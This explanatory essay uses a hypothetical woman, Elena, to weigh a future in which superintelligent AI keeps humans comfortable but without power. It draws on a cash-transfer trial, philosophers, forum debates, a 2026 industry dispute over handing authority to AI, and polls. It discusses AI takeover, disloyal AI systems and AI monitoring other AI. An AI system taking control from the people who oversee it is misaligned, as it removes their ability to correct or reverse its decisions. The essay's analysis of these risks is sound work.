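Some of the best evidence on what people do with money they haven't earned comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit whose funders include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Starting in late 2020, the economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues randomly assigned 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois to two groups. They paid 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years and the other 2,000, the comparison group, $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old. Their households had earned just under $30,000 on average in the year before they enrolled, so the larger payment raised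 household income by about 40 percent.

In working papers from 2024, the researchers reported that people who got $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to take part in the labor market. They spent the largest share of the freed time on leisure. At first they felt less stressed and had more reliable access to food, but these gains soon faded. By the second year, the researchers could rule out even very small improvements in mental health.

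Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed in some other important way, so the trial is strong evidence about what it tested. But it is weak evidence about Elena, because the payments ended after three years and were too small to live on, so nearly everybody still needed a job. A recipient who wanted to feel useful could find work, and her neighbors worked too. Researchers can't run a trial in which everybody loses their job at once and ends up rich.

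These differences could have opposite effects. People might worry less if the payments lasted for life, so the mental health benefits could be larger and last longer. But someone whom nobody will ever need again could suffer in a way that no participant did. The safest conclusion is that extra money relieves shortages but may not make people feel better for long.

### Being marginal and being dependent

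Elena could eat the same meals and live in the same house under two different arrangements. In the first, her town owns its land and power supply, and controls AI guards that could inflict heavy losses on anyone who tried to seize either one. In the second, one AI system provides everything and could stop tomorrow, although it never has. She is marginal in both cases because she has no influence over the wider world, but she is dependent only in the second.

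People can be marginal or dependent without being both. The Swiss are marginal in that they make up about 0.1 percent of the world's population and have little say in what most other countries do, but few people pity them for it. Indians made up most of the British Empire's subjects, but they were dependent because officials in London could overrule them.

Dependence matters partly because the provider might stop its support. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 each year, Elena has only a 45 percent chance of being supported for another 800 years. A defended share carries some risk too, but its owners can respond to a threat, while Elena could only ask the provider to reconsider.

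Dependence may be bad even if the risk is zero. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. The slave of a kind master may live comfortably, but he has to keep pleasing the master. Elena might likewise avoid criticizing the provider, or teach her great-great-grandson to charm it. If she objected to a new factory that would spoil her view, she would be asking for a favor, whereas an owner could refuse permission.

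The LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov, who considers a future much like Elena's likely, offers a possible answer in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He points out that people obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics doesn't coerce anyone. He thinks a superintelligent AI could similarly run the world and leave weaker minds to make their own decisions.

The comparison with physics works only if the AI system is as unresponsive to flattery as gravity is. If the provider had permanently bound itself to a fixed rule, so that nothing Elena said or did could affect her support, she would have no master to please. But if it can revise the rule at any time, she is still at its mercy. The drawback of a permanent rule is that nobody could correct it if it left out something people turned out to need.

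A reader of Nesov's post objects that such an arrangement is fragile. The reader argues that humanity would die out if AI systems valued humans slightly less relative to other uses of the same resources, and that the systems would share real power if they valued humans slightly more. This overstates how narrow the range is, since AI systems that wanted to spend anything from a billionth to a thousandth of all resources on people could give them a life like Elena's. But the reader is right that people in the second arrangement couldn't do much if the provider's values changed.

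The town would need guard machines to defend its share against machines far more capable than people, and it would then depend on those guards. Citizens of democracies already depend on armies that could overthrow their governments. They are better off than subjects of a military government because their army takes orders from people they elect. The guard machines would give Elena similar security, as long as they actually followed the town's instructions.

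### Meaning without necessary work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do everything better than they can. Losing paid work is the easier part, because people could fill their days with hobbies, exercise, study and raising children. But many of these activities would lose their practical purpose too. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brain. Parents might find that a robot was better at comforting their child.

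Bostrom offers several replies. Pleasure doesn't need a purpose, and technology could make people feel much better than they do now. People could also have rich experiences, such as contemplating beauty or truth. They could do activities like dancing for the sake of the activity itself. They could adopt artificial purposes by playing games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Some purposes would also survive because they require a particular person. For example, if Elena has promised her late husband that she will remember him, a robot can't keep that promise for her.

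He also distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. Technology might remove the feeling, but a person who happily counted blades of grass for a thousand years would still have a boring life. If that matters, a provider couldn't show that people were flourishing just by measuring how satisfied they felt.

Other writers are much less hopeful about this future. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who asked Anthropic's model Claude to improve a speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible. The friend had never speedrun the game, but had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. This is a problem for the idea that games can replace work, because AI can take over games too.

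Players can protect a game by agreeing on who may compete. Zhou describes a record set in a category that already allowed software tools. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people still play one another, follow human champions and ban computer help. Work that people value for its results is harder to protect. For example, a doctor who wants to cure a disease doesn't want a separate category for cures that humans discovered unaided.

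Elena can still matter to the people around her, since her great-great-grandson wants her and her quartet needs a cellist. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, doubts this would be secure. She sees almost no satisfying answer to how people would stay useful to one another, and thinks even their relationships are uncertain. If a machine friend is always patient and a machine cellist never misses a note, Elena's friends may stop coming on Tuesdays. Or they might still prefer her because she is Elena, much as people prefer their own children's drawings to better ones.

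Many people enjoy retirement, which offers some reassurance. But retired people can look back on a career and live among younger people who still keep society running, and someone born into Elena's world could do neither.

Much of this problem would exist even if humans owned the whole universe. If machines do everything better, a doctor loses her purpose whether humanity gets a billionth of all resources or all of them. Being marginal also keeps people from deciding together how the world should be. People may want to do that themselves even if a machine would do it better, just as Elena wants to remember her husband herself. She can still help decide what happens to the parks and the school, but not anything that shapes the world her great-great-grandson will live in.

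### Whether a pleasant future can be a catastrophe

Elena, who is rich but has no influence, is an example of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call humanity's permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe. They worry that the loss of influence would be practically irreversible. Elena's comfort doesn't remove this concern, because people who later disliked the direction of events would have no way to change it.

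Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define existential catastrophe by lost potential. In 2002, Bostrom included outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". On either definition, a catastrophe could leave everyone alive and happy, because humanity could still have lost most of what it might have achieved.

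Nesov estimates that a civilization from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. With 100 billion stars in each, that is 400 quintillion stars. If humanity could have supported 10 billion people around one in every million of those stars but keeps only the Sun, it loses the chance of 400 trillion populations as large as today's.

Whether this outcome is good depends heavily on how marginal people are. The 0.01 percent that Shulman and Bostrom propose would amount to 400,000 galaxies. Humanity would have a vast amount of room, though almost no influence over the rest. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible would still regret the other 99.99 percent.

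Whether the rest is lost depends on what the AI systems do with it. Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, and Ord explains that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Most of the potential may be realized without us if AI systems have experiences and fill the galaxies with wonderful lives, but nearly all of it is lost if they fill them with machinery that nobody enjoys. Elena's life could be the same in both futures, so we can learn very little from her happiness about how much good the universe contains.

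Nesov defines the future of humanity more narrowly. It can include minds that were never human, but it excludes alien AI systems unless humanity, on reflection, accepts them as a good part of its future. He uses *permanent disempowerment* to mean that this future of humanity gets a tiny part of what it could have had and can never get more. He expects the quality of life within that part to be very good, because a superintelligent AI would have no use for people and so no practical reason to create bad conditions for them. People, by contrast, mistreat farm animals because it is a cheap way to get meat.

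In his view, people would lose the chance to keep growing. A mind can do only so much computing with a given amount of matter, so people with a small allotment could never become as capable as the strongest AI systems. After the stars burn out and resources run down, the limits would tighten and eventually restrict how long anyone could live. Elena wouldn't notice any of this for billions of years, but it would matter much more to someone who hoped to grow without limit.

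Nesov guessed that humanity has about a 2 percent chance of getting a significant part of the reachable universe, a 20 percent chance of extinction, and perhaps a 1 percent chance of a future warped against people's wishes. That leaves about 77 percent for futures something like Elena's. These are rough personal guesses, based on the assumption that AI systems will care about people at least slightly.

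He also uses the size of the loss to argue for delay. Because the universe is expanding, a galaxy moves permanently out of reach every few years. Waiting 1,000 years to build superintelligent AI would lose humanity a few hundred galaxies, less than one ten-millionth of the total. If humanity hurried and ended up with a single star, it would lose practically everything. This comparison holds only if humanity could survive the wait and keep everyone from building the technology. Nesov argues that a civilization able to enforce such a pause could probably manage the other dangers it creates too.

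Waiting would harm the people alive now, because most of them would die before AI could extend their lives. Nesov suggests they could have their bodies frozen in the hope that later technology could revive them, and sees how few people choose this as a sign that few take the argument from longer lives seriously. That inference seems too quick, since people may doubt that freezing works. Somebody who would rather give her mother another century than secure distant galaxies for strangers has a real reason to prefer Elena's world.

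### What people care about most

Carl Shulman thinks most people would make that kind of choice. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that people care far more about whether they, their loved ones and their society will be killed than about whether they will control the "cosmic endowment", all the resources humanity could one day reach. He was replying to Soares, who had said it hardly mattered whether people ended up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or dead, compared with securing those resources.

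Shulman's complaint was partly about honesty. He argued that if people would probably survive with a small share, telling them they would almost certainly die would mislead those who care mostly about survival. It would frighten them into supporting a goal that matters more to the speaker than to them. He compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone.

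Soares denied that he was misleading anybody, since he expected people to die in the ordinary sense of the word. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. Shulman replied that he had in mind a small share of resources, which needn't involve either restriction. Soares also disputed that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families. Many say so when asked, but he guessed that on reflection they would realize they were mistaken.

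Shulman is right that death and a small share are very different outcomes, and that people who give warnings should say which one they mean. Soares's claim about reflection is hard to test, because nobody knows what a billion people would want after thinking carefully about galaxies. Some people make large sacrifices for strangers and future generations, but that doesn't show that they want as many people as possible to exist.

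Elena might also care little about owning other galaxies but still mind very much that she has no say in how her own civilization works. Neither man discussed this possibility at length.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. The Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic, who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning is that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over authority would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

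Axios linked the view to earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Speaking to the *New York Times* in February about decisions on which lives or safety depend, he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps using criteria derived from human values. But he also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

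Rivals objected to the whole idea. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a conference that month, he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposes letting AI govern society but has mixed views on letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that he also accused rival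 executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they repeat slogans about human control without building anything different.

Axios stood by its story. Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees and finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The quotations show that Amodei has considered giving AI a great deal of authority, but not that he wants it to rule. All the executives involved sell AI and have an interest in sounding trustworthy.

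Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful, but the two overlap. Driving a car is a task, while deciding who deserves an income is government, even if a computer could do it quickly and well. The economy in his 2024 essay would make people dependent in Pettit's sense, since they would have to behave in ways that AI systems chose to reward. Handing over many tasks could have a similar effect if nobody still understood how they fit together. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years no human will understand finance, politics or science.

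Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures group, thinks many people in the industry already expect machines to replace humans as the driving force of society. He calls this expectation a "silent consensus", and said in a lecture at Harvard that people agree on it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He published a version of the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views are his own.

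Some people defend handing control to AI on its merits. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it shared their values, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". If the AI really did know and want what was best, human control could only make things worse, except for the value of people deciding for themselves. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that it did, when most of humanity would have agreed to this, and what democracy would mean under it.

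*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that opponents of a handover have no workable alternative if they keep building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed using AI to monitor other AI, so that systems loyal to people stay ahead of disloyal ones. Mowshowitz points out that this requires a limit on how fast AI improves, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. The only plan that Mowshowitz thinks would avoid both a handover and something at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

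If he is right, the executives' public agreement about human control is weak evidence of what will happen. A life like Elena's could come about without anyone approving it. Companies and governments could hand decisions to AI one at a time because it makes them better than people do, and later find that they can't take those decisions back.

### What Americans say they want

Few Americans seem to want such a future, even when it goes well. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies describe as success.

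| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68 percent |
| See a future run by AI negatively | 67 percent |
| Oppose a world without work | 65 percent |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59 percent |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58 percent |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45 percent |

Only 20 percent welcomed a world without work, and 15 percent were unsure. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain majorities this large. A separate poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC found similar concern about control. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A survey in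 the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) found that Americans also fear AI will make work less meaningful.

These answers count against the idea that people care only about survival and comfort, but they don't support Soares either, because wanting humans to make major decisions is different from wanting to settle other galaxies. The answers also don't show people's reasons. Someone who opposes a world without work may dread idleness, or may just doubt that anyone would keep paying her once her employer didn't need her. She might change her mind after a century of good health by the sea. Pollsters could learn more by describing Elena's life twice, once with a share her town can defend and once with a share an AI system can withdraw, and asking people how much comfort they would give up to have the first.
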